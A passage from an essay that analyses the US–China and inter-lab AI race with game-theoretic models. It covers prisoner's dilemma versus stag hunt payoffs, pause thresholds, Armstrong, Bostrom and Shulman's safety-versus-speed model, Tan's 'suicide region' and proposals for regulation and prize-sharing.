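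Aschenbrenner's moral argument is that a dictatorship with superintelligence could be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or join a coup. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with robots programmed to obey. AI could also watch every citizen and test each one for disloyalty with near-perfect lie detection. He thinks these powers would remove nearly every threat that dictatorships have historically faced. If so, the people of the winning country and their descendants would also lose.

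He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and his fear doesn't rest on American values being better. He wants to keep the means of correcting mistakes, such as competition and experiment, which a permanent dictatorship would abolish. This is a good reason to fear lock-in by anybody, but it is a reason to favor an American victory only if the United States would leave those means in place.

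In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed four tools that autocracies could use against their own people: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advisers on strategy. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he entirely rejects mass surveillance and propaganda at home. He also worries that a handful of people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Anthropic nonetheless singles out the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

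Some people in China have the same fear about American companies. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a viral blog post, translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). He thought society might end up either communist and prosperous or like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies control most resources, and he asked readers to guess which would happen if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI for ever. Liu dislikes the race and expects AI to overtake him at his speciality, but he keeps working because other companies would go ahead without him. China's Commerce Ministry has made the more ordinary complaint that the United States wants a "monopoly of the AI industry" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

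### From a better model to a beaten army

The day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, objected to its passage on China. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he calls the argument that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

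He objects that Amodei goes straight from leading in AI to dominating other countries. A country might lead in frontier models while another leads in robotics, manufacturing or putting AI to use, and a lead in models may vanish with the next release. Even with better models, somebody still has to find the minerals for drones, build the factories, train the engineers and get the finished drones to the battlefield.

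This is a fair criticism of Amodei's passage, which offers drones as an example and explains no further. Aschenbrenner does try to supply the missing steps. He argues that AI would improve robotics and manufacturing along with everything else, and that robot factories would then produce weapons in enormous numbers. But his Gulf War example doesn't support this, because the coalition won with weapons it had already built and crews it had already trained. The war shows what an army can do with better weapons, but not how quickly a country with better research can equip one. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who argue that any invention, even a brilliant one, has to go through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner admits that such frictions could slow things down, but expects AI to overcome them within years.

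The best reply to Bauschard is therefore that hacking needs no new factories. He grants that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or counter. Such attacks would amount to domination only if they disabled most of the rival's forces and kept them disabled.

It is unclear how large a lead a country would need to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest numbering AI systems by capability. Supporters of racing seem to assume that once the leader reaches a certain level, it could dominate everyone below that level, even a rival just one level behind. But dominance may require a wide gap, such as a leader at level 30 and a rival at level 15. In that case, a country could reach every level first without ever being far enough ahead to dominate anyone.

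Bauschard also accuses Amodei of a contradiction. When Amodei writes about safety, AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China, it seems to do whatever the Chinese government wants. However, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that *even if they avoided it* they could dominate democracies. He can fear both without contradiction. But this answer weakens the argument, because China could dominate others with its AI only if it kept control of it, so Chinese domination must be less likely than a Chinese lead.

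The same is true of every other step. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that automated research greatly accelerates progress. Suppose three further steps each have a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones happen: the leader is still well ahead at that point, it keeps control of its AI, and it turns its technology into usable military power before its rivals can respond. The chance that all four happen is then only 24 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones, but they show how someone could find every step of the argument likely and its conclusion unlikely. An incomplete argument can still be worth worrying about, since a government that saw a 24 per cent chance of subjugation would go to great lengths to avoid falling behind.

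## If losing is worse than winning is good, should a rival race?

A government may race to develop transformative AI even if it expects only modest benefits from winning. It may expect others to catch up within a few years if it wins, but fear that a rival who won would keep its lead permanently. Such a government races mainly to avoid losing, and its reason to race seems stronger the worse losing looks compared with winning, which is called the asymmetry argument for racing.

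Victory might be brief, because a lead lasts only if the winner stops the loser from catching up. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that would take conquest, the destruction of the loser's ability to do AI research, or a credible threat of annihilation. The article calls an unprovoked attack of this kind "a moral abomination" and warns that it would probably cause escalation, including nuclear escalation. A government unwilling to do any of this should expect its lead to fade.

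Yet one side's victory is the other side's defeat. If losers can catch up, defeat is temporary too, and the asymmetry between winning and losing disappears. It returns only if the two sides would behave differently in victory, so the argument depends on the belief that we would spare them and they would not spare us. Aschenbrenner comes close to this belief when he proposes a generous deal for a defeated China but doesn't count on the CCP to be as generous. A Chinese official who believed the reverse would have the same reason to race, and at least one of these beliefs would be wrong.

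Scholars of international relations call this kind of problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), pointed out that no authority can enforce agreements between states. Even if every state wants to preserve the status quo, cooperation that would benefit them all may therefore bring disaster to a state whose partners don't cooperate, as in the stag hunt.

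A government that plans for the worst case also has reason to race if defeat is the worst possible outcome. It could lose either way, but racing gives it a chance to win. But if AI could ruin everyone, ruin is the worst case whether or not the government races, because the rival's AI could cause it too. Comparing worst cases then favors neither racing nor holding back, so the government has to ask how likely each outcome is.

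### Adding ruin to the race

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* does this with a simple model. It responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can strike back if attacked. But Ash wrote that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a side that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. He thought deterrence could work only if the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

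The essay's reply first distinguishes building nuclear weapons from firing them. Suppose that building weapons costs 1, and that a side that has them can take 2 from a side that doesn't. If only one side builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, each wastes 1. Building is better whatever the other side does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Firing the weapons, by contrast, is a stag hunt. In the essay's example, both sides get 0 if neither strikes, while a side that strikes alone gets −2 because the other retaliates. But a side that expects an attack does better to strike (−4) than to wait (−5), since its strike destroys some of the enemy's weapons. If building a superintelligence is like firing a weapon, as Ash says, and may destroy the side that does it, the AI race may be a stag hunt too.

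In the essay's model of the AI race, two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. Winning with an AI that stays under control is worth W. Losing to a rival that controls its AI is worth L, which is negative, and ruin is worth D, which is also negative. The chance that the winner's AI brings ruin is q. If both sides pause, nothing happens, and each gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A's expected payoffs are then:

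| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | (1 − q)L + qD |
| **A races** | (1 − q)W + qD | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD |

If B races, A faces the same risk of ruin whatever it does, so qD appears in both payoffs and does not affect the choice. Racing is better by (1 − q)(W − L)/2. This is positive as long as winning is better than losing and ruin is not certain, so A should race.

If B pauses, A gets 0 by pausing and (1 − q)W + qD by racing. Writing |D| for the size of the loss from ruin, pausing is better when q|D| is greater than (1 − q)W. That happens when q is above a threshold:

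q* = W / (W + |D|)

Below the threshold, racing is better whatever B does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, at least if losing is as bad as winning is good, which the essay assumes for simplicity. Above the threshold, each side does best by matching the other's choice, and the game is a stag hunt.

| How bad ruin is compared with how good winning is | Threshold q* |
|---|---|
| Equally large (\|D\| = W) | 50% |
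| 9 times as large (\|D\| = 9W) | 10% |
| 99 times as large (\|D\| = 99W) | 1% |

Ash's figure of more than 50 per cent is therefore right only for someone who thinks ruin is no worse than winning is good. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. Anyone who shares their estimate and thinks ruin is more than nine times as bad as winning is good should be willing to pause if the rival does.

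The threshold doesn't depend on L. If B has paused, A can't lose the race, so the fear of losing gives A no reason to run it. A side that thinks defeat would be a hundred times worse than victory would be good has the same threshold as a side that would hardly mind losing. This answers the asymmetry argument, because in this model the fear of losing, however strong, can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

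### How sure a side has to be

L does matter if A isn't sure that B will pause. The essay doesn't work out how sure A would have to be, so the figures that follow extend its model.

Suppose that ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1, D = −9) and has a 20 per cent chance (q = 0.2). Racing against a side that pauses is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so if B pauses, A is worse off by 1 for racing. If B races, A gains (1 − q)(W − L)/2 by racing too, where L is the value of defeat. That gain is 0.8 when L is −1, and 4 when L is −9, which makes defeat as bad as ruin.

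A should pause only if the chance that B will pause is greater than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the cost. That is 0.8/1.8, or 44 per cent, when L is −1, and 4/5, or 80 per cent, when L is −9. The same calculation for other levels of risk gives:

| Chance of ruin | Assurance needed if L = −1 | Assurance needed if L = −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
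| 50% | 11% | 38% |

So rivals who fear losing can still reach a stable agreement not to race, but each needs more confidence that the other will keep it. A greater risk of ruin lowers the confidence needed. If that risk is large enough, even a side that dreads defeat as much as ruin can reasonably hold back without being sure that its rival will.

The more each side fears losing, the more both would gain by pausing together, and the harder it would be for them to do so. With a 20 per cent chance of ruin, a mutual race is worth −1.8 to each side if L is −1, and −5 if L is −9, while a mutual pause is worth 0 in both cases.

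This fits what Jervis found with a prisoner's dilemma. The abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* lists conditions that make cooperation more likely, including that each side would lose little by being exploited and that each expects the other to cooperate. In the AI model, a side that would lose less needs less assurance, and the assurance is its expectation that the other will cooperate.

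Two sides can fail to reach an agreement that both would have kept. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, a paper on mutual suspicion between states, defines a trustworthy state as one whose best response to cooperation is to cooperate. In the AI race, a state is trustworthy if it puts the chance of ruin above its own threshold. Suppose A and B are both trustworthy, but each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other isn't. An untrustworthy state always races, so neither can be more than 70 per cent sure that the other will pause. That is enough for them to pause if L is −1, but if L is −9, they both race.

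Penalties for cheating would not be strictly necessary here, since neither side wants to cheat. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that the hard part is verification and assurance. Inspections could help even if they didn't change either side's payoffs, because the obstacle is what each side believes about the other.

A government can't treat those beliefs as fixed when deciding whether to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, partly by convincing it that it must race to avoid domination and partly by making mutual restraint look hopeless. If so, a government that keeps racing until it is 80 per cent sure its rival will hold back may never become that sure, partly because of its own racing.

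### How good is winning, and how bad is losing?

A commenter on the essay objected that W might be larger than |D|. Ruin kills everyone now alive, but the winner might get to use the resources of the whole reachable universe to pursue its own values. If winning were nine times as good as ruin is bad, the threshold would be 90 per cent, and racing against a rival that had paused would be worthwhile at any risk of ruin below that.

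The commenter doubted that real leaders do this sort of calculation, but then noticed a more personal version of it. Building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. An elderly ruler might have only a few years to lose and thousands to gain. The essay's author replied that government officials aren't yet thinking about life extension in this context, though the heads of AI companies may be. The people who decide have their own payoffs, so an agreement that is in a country's interest may not be in its leader's.

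The commenter also pointed out that a victorious rival probably wouldn't wipe out the losers, and might share most of their values. That would make L less negative, or even positive. The threshold doesn't change, but A needs less assurance about B. If a rival's victory is half as good as one's own (L = 0.5), with the other figures as before, A should pause if it is more than 17 per cent sure of B.

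When winning is better than losing is bad, a third kind of game, which game theorists call Deadlock, can also appear if the risk of ruin is very low. In a Deadlock, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, so they have no use for an agreement to stop. If L is −0.5, for instance, this happens when the chance of ruin is below about 3 per cent.

Leaders may find this less comforting than their citizens do. The commenter thinks most people in control of a superintelligence would bring about very good futures in the long run, but that their political enemies would fare worst in the short run. The leaders who would negotiate a pause have the most to fear from a rival's victory, so they may demand more assurance than their countries need.

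### If the rival is already racing

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance researcher David Tan reaches a much gloomier conclusion about the danger of ruin. Tan models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. A disaster would hit both players whoever caused it, so the loss lowers the payoff from waiting as well as the payoff from deploying. The losses cancel out when a player compares the two options, so the prospect of disaster deters neither player, however large the disaster would be.

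Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which deploying is rational even though the expected result is negative. A Lowy Institute commentary applies the term to the present situation, claiming that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

The same cancellation occurs in the essay's model when B races. With a 20 per cent chance of ruin and L at −9, racing is worth −5 to A and holding back is worth −9, so A races despite the terrible expected result. Tan and the essay agree about how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, but disagree about whether to assume that the rival will race.

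Tan assumes by default that the opponent will accelerate. He contrasts this with a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who examine the choice before the race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. So Tan's result applies to a race that nobody can call off, and doesn't show that two governments still able to talk to each other would be unable to stop.

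Tan also finds that the suicide region grows as the disaster gets worse. In the essay's model, a worse disaster lowers what both sides can expect from the race but doesn't change A's best reply to a racing rival. The region grows because more of the races they would rationally join have a negative expected value, not because danger encourages racing.

The cancellation also requires the chance of ruin to be the same whether one side races or both do. The essay assumes this on the grounds that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it, so only the winner's AI matters. If the loser's AI could also cause ruin, joining the race would add to the danger. Suppose each side's AI has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing ruin. The chance of ruin would then be 20 per cent with one racer and 36 per cent with two, since the chance that neither AI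 causes it is 64 per cent.

If L is −1, A now gets −2.6 by pausing while B races and −3.2 by racing too. Pausing is therefore better whatever B does, and A needs no assurance that B will pause. The essay's author acknowledges in the comments that this can happen over a wide range of high risks. But if L is −9, defeat is as bad for A as ruin, so A still does better to race if B races, because it has nothing left to protect by pausing. A then has to be 76 per cent sure that B will pause before it pauses itself.

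One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to share the prize, which would reduce the reward for deploying first. Sharing would also help in the essay's model, because the closer L is to W, the less assurance each side needs. But the loser would have to be able to rely on the promise to share even after the winner no longer needed its cooperation.

A side that expects its rival to race may also try to stop it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would give the highest economic growth, and finds that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The option of sabotage makes restraint harder to achieve, because a country afraid of losing can try to hold its rival back as well as speed itself up.

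### If a pause only delays the contest

The essay's threshold leaves out L because if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and so nobody loses. But a pause might only postpone the race, in which case a side that stopped today could still lose later.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model such a contest between two states, each of which either races or pauses. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. Even if both pause, one of them eventually wins. The loser's share of the benefits ranges from nothing to as much as the winner gets.

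Here the winner's advantage affects how bad a catastrophe must be for a mutual pause to be stable. For two equally capable states with little doubt that the technology is feasible, the formulas imply that a state can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent by racing while the other pauses. If total defeat counts as zero and the winner takes all, a mutual pause is stable only if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the value of victory, 0.8 times is enough.

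The essay's model changes in the same way if a mutual pause leads to a later race that is perfectly safe but still has a loser. The pause is then worth (W + L)/2 to each side instead of 0, and the threshold becomes (W + |L|) / [2(W + |D|)]. If W is 1 and D is −9, the threshold is still 10 per cent when L is −1, but it rises to 50 per cent when L is −9. If L is −9 and the chance of ruin is 20 per cent, a side would race even if it were certain that its rival would pause, because racing would be worth −1 to it and pausing −4, so the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

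The asymmetry argument is therefore much stronger against a temporary pause than against a permanent settlement. A country terrified of losing gains little from a six-month halt if the race then resumes on the same terms. It would have more reason to agree if the halt would probably lead to measures that made defeat less likely or less terrible, such as limits on what a winner could do.

The essay's threshold is the same for a favourite and an underdog, since it concerns racing against a side that has stopped, but the two need different levels of assurance before they pause. With L at −9 and a 20 per cent chance of ruin, a side that would win a mutual race four times in five needs to be 86 per cent sure that its rival will pause too. The underdog needs to be only 62 per cent sure, because racing does less for a side that will probably lose anyway.

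Roussel and colleagues find that the underdog may be harder to persuade to pause than the favourite. An underdog with a 20 per cent chance of winning when both states pause can raise that chance to 53 per cent by racing while the favourite pauses. If the winner takes everything, catastrophe would have to be 3.1 times as bad as a safe victory is good before the underdog would join a pause, compared with 1.6 times for equally matched states. In some cases, the favourite pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the underdog races because it sees a chance to win.

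### More than one move

So far we have assumed that each side moves once, without seeing what the other does. In practice, companies and governments can watch each other and change course, which might make restraint easier or harder.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game that poses a dilemma only when it is repeated. In each round, players choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development earns a player more whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn 2 each while two safe ones earn 1 each. In a single round, both players are therefore better off being unsafe.

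But the risk builds up over the race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe would get 68 each if there were no risk, so they do worse than the safe pair once the chance of losing everything over the race exceeds about 13 per cent. In this game the risk falls on each player separately, whereas in the models of the AI race a disaster ruins everyone. Still, the finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is what one would expect of people who race mainly to avoid losing.

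In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh take up Amodei's call to pace the frontier and ask whether two profit-seeking firms might do it without government intervention. In their model, the firms can respond to each other at any time. Each can develop AI at any speed from a complete pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

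Both firms' profits grow more slowly if they keep pace with safety than if they both race. Suppose that racing would make profits grow by 10 per cent a year and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing would halve that growth to 5 per cent, so both firms would prefer pacing if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5 per cent a year.

Two firms may still race even if both would prefer to pace. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risks, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. When the risk is high, the firms can sustain pacing, and unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research favours pacing, but a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

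A stable pause therefore does not depend on the one-move assumption. Repeated moves can also reduce the fear of being left behind. In the essay's model, a side that pauses while its rival races cannot respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, so trusting a rival for one more week risks only about a week's progress.

This reassurance depends on no lead in their model being final. A firm that falls behind loses profits but can always catch up. If a lead became permanent at some threshold, as Aschenbrenner expects, the last move before that threshold would be much like the one-move game, with the full value of L at stake. Both sides could see that moment coming, so they might start to distrust each other well before it arrived.

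A rival can also respond only to what it sees, so Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. The longer that lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. A competitor that fears losing therefore has a reason to want early knowledge of what its rival is building, and to share the same about its own work in return.

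## How much risk do rivals accept when defeat counts as ruin?

In the games described so far, each side either races or holds back. But developers also choose how carefully to race. A company can spend another month testing a system or release it now. Testing makes a disaster less likely, but it gives rivals time to release theirs first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much risk rival teams accept in a race to build the first AI, and several later papers extend the model. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team.

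A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is what people claim when they say the loser loses everything.

### How safe the leader can afford to be

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader picks safety s, the follower can still win by picking a safety just below s − d, because it then gains more by skimping than it lacks in capability. Its AI would work with a probability of almost s − d, so undercutting the leader is worth almost s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts if

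s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can't be safer than d/e without losing the race, and it has no reason to be less safe. So it picks exactly d/e, or 1 if d is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.1, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
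| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0% |

The follower's column uses a result from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023): the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. This gives the two teams equal scores, and the leader wins the tie. If the follower took less risk, the leader could take more precautions and still win, but then the follower would be tempted to cut its own precautions to get ahead.

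When defeat counts as ruin, the follower takes no precautions at all, because disaster would be no worse for it than losing. The leader wins, but to stay in front it accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to its rival's success. With two teams, the leader would be no less safe there than at an enmity of 1, because the follower already takes no precautions at 1.

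Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity in this sense depends on how much power the technology gives the winner, as well as on hostility. Two states that hate each other would still cut few corners in a race to build a new fighter jet, because losing would do them little harm. So e can be close to 1 only if the rival is frightening and the technology would let it do what people fear.

### What the rivals know

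Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows the capability of every team, as in the case just worked out.

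They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill usually decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. With n teams, the equilibrium safety is μ/(en) when nobody knows anything, and x/(en − e + 1) for a team that knows only its own capability, x. In both cases safety cannot exceed 1. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

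| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 19% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Whether private or public information is safer depends on how much skill matters. If each team knows only its own capabilities, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. If capabilities are public, even strong teams take risks when they are closely matched. As skill becomes more important, the chance that all the teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are closely matched, so keeping capabilities private becomes safer than making them public.

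Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With full enmity, public information and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five. The exception is when information is private and skill matters a lot, because more teams then make it less likely that a weak one wins.

In all of this, the team with the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first team wins with probability

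e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where the e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 in score gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 88 per cent when m is 20. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the limit in which m is infinite.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a rival's chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether the race is safer when rivals know how close they are to each other. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and private information is safer when it is above. Public information leads rivals to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but to cut their precautions drastically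 if they discover that they are close. The second effect is weak when luck plays a large part, since even a close rival then gains little by skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that openness helps early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can pace themselves more easily if they can see what their rivals are doing. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond to each other over time, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Rivals who hope to agree on limits therefore have a reason for openness even late in a race.

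Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

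By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles, so it built most of them after learning that it was far ahead. Under the model, discovering a tenfold advantage should have led it to relax. The case supports the idea that false beliefs about a rival can start a race, but not the idea that correcting those beliefs will stop it.

A bigger lead may not make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when enmity is high, a wider gap in that model increases the risk. The formula d/e implies that a wider gap reduces the risk at every level of enmity.

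The loser may also deploy its AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous the more safety depends on the loser's precautions. The loser is likely to be the less careful team, and each team has less reason to be careful when its precautions protect it less.

### When ruin drops out of the calculation

Tan's "suicide region" comes from a model in which the players choose when to deploy instead of how safe to be. More time means more safety research, so an AI deployed later is more likely to be safe. Let π be the chance that an AI deployed now is safe, V its value if it is, I the cost of the investment, and D the loss that a disaster inflicts on each player. The player that deploys second gets a share, S, of the prize. The two options are then worth:

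- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π]. But it is worth more than nothing only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]. The suicide region is the range of V between these two thresholds.

Tan assumes that the winner takes practically everything, so that S is about 0. To see how much depends on this, suppose that I is 1, D is 50 and the chance of safety is 80 per cent:

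| Second player's share | Players rush to deploy if V is above | Deployment is worthwhile if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 13.75 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 19.6 |
| 45% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 48% | 31.3 | 26.4 |

The loss from disaster cancels out regardless of how the prize is shared, and in this example the suicide region disappears only when the second player gets about 48 per cent. The region therefore doesn't depend on a strict winner-take-all prize, but the split does affect how soon the players rush. They deploy an AI worth 1.25 when there is no sharing, but wait until it is worth ten times as much when the second player gets 45 per cent. When the disaster is very large compared with the investment, only an almost equal split eliminates the region.

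Tan's result depends more on another assumption, that if one player waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous AI. Suppose instead that the rival would use the extra time to raise the chance of safety from 80 to 90 per cent. If the winner takes everything, waiting reduces the expected loss from 10 to 5, and a player deploys first only if V is above 7.5 instead of 1.25. The size of the disaster affects the decision again because waiting makes the disaster less likely.

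The same reasoning can intensify the race. If a player believes its rival's AI has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, letting the rival go first raises the expected loss from 10 to 15. The player would then deploy first even if its own AI were worth nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and thinks Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified racing in this way. Two companies can each believe they are the safer one, in which case a greater fear of disaster makes both race harder.

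In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a worse disaster does make rivals more careful. They define e as the gap between victory and defeat divided by the gap between victory and ruin. If victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and ruin −9, as in one version of the earlier game between racing and pausing, e is 0.2, and a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If ruin is worth −19, e falls to 0.1 and the same leader takes full precautions. The follower has to accept more risk than the leader to win, so the severity of ruin still affects the decision. The two models differ in whether overtaking a rival makes disaster more likely, and we can't tell from either model which is true of AI development.

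Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster that most people survive, would barely slow the race unless it led to rules that changed the payoffs. The partial pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are only weak evidence against this prediction, since the model is about the final decision to deploy.

### When regulation helps

One rule Tan suggests would require anyone deploying an AI to put down a deposit, which they would forfeit if the AI lacked an independent safety certificate. Only the player that deployed would face the penalty, so it wouldn't cancel out between the rivals. To make the players wait as long as is best for them jointly, the deposit would have to be twice the loss that a disaster inflicts on each. Tan admits that nobody could post that much against global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

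Other researchers doubt that discouraging risk always helps. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whoever is doing well. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move. The careless developers work faster, but each risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

In a short race where the final prize is worth far more than any profits along the way, a loser gets almost nothing, just like a developer that suffers a disaster, so here too defeat counts as ruin. If the prize is worth 1, two careful developers finish together and get 0.5 each. If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast and their chance of disaster is p, two of them also split the prize, but because they finish sooner, each earns 0.75(1 − p) in the same time. Both are therefore better off careful if p is above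 33 per cent.

Carefulness spreads only at much higher levels of risk. A careless developer that meets a careful one wins the whole prize and earns 1.5(1 − p), while the careful one gets nothing. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, carefulness pays better only if 0.5 is more than 2.25(1 − p), which requires p to be above 78 per cent. This leaves three zones:

| Chance of disaster | Better for the developers | What spreads |
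|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 33% to 78% | Carefulness | Carelessness |
| Above 78% | Carefulness | Carefulness |

Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed only in the middle zone. Below it, rules would hold back useful innovation, and above it, developers would be careful anyway. As more developers join the race, the middle zone grows and the top one disappears, because it becomes more likely that a careless developer wins.

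In a long race, where profits along the way matter more than the final prize, careful developers usually do well. Developers can then be more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest that policy should encourage some risk-taking.

These conclusions are based only on the developers' own gains and losses. The zones for a short race stay the same when a disaster also harms other participants in the race, but the analysis leaves out everyone who isn't racing. A 30 per cent chance of disaster may be a good bet for two companies splitting a fortune but a terrible one for the public, if the disaster would reach it. So the argument against regulating low-risk races applies to commercial setbacks but not to AI that could ruin everyone.

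### Sharing the prize

To be safer, the leader has to change what the follower expects from defeat. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity matters in the derivation of d/e. The follower's temptation to undercut limits the leader's precautions, however much the leader dreads losing.

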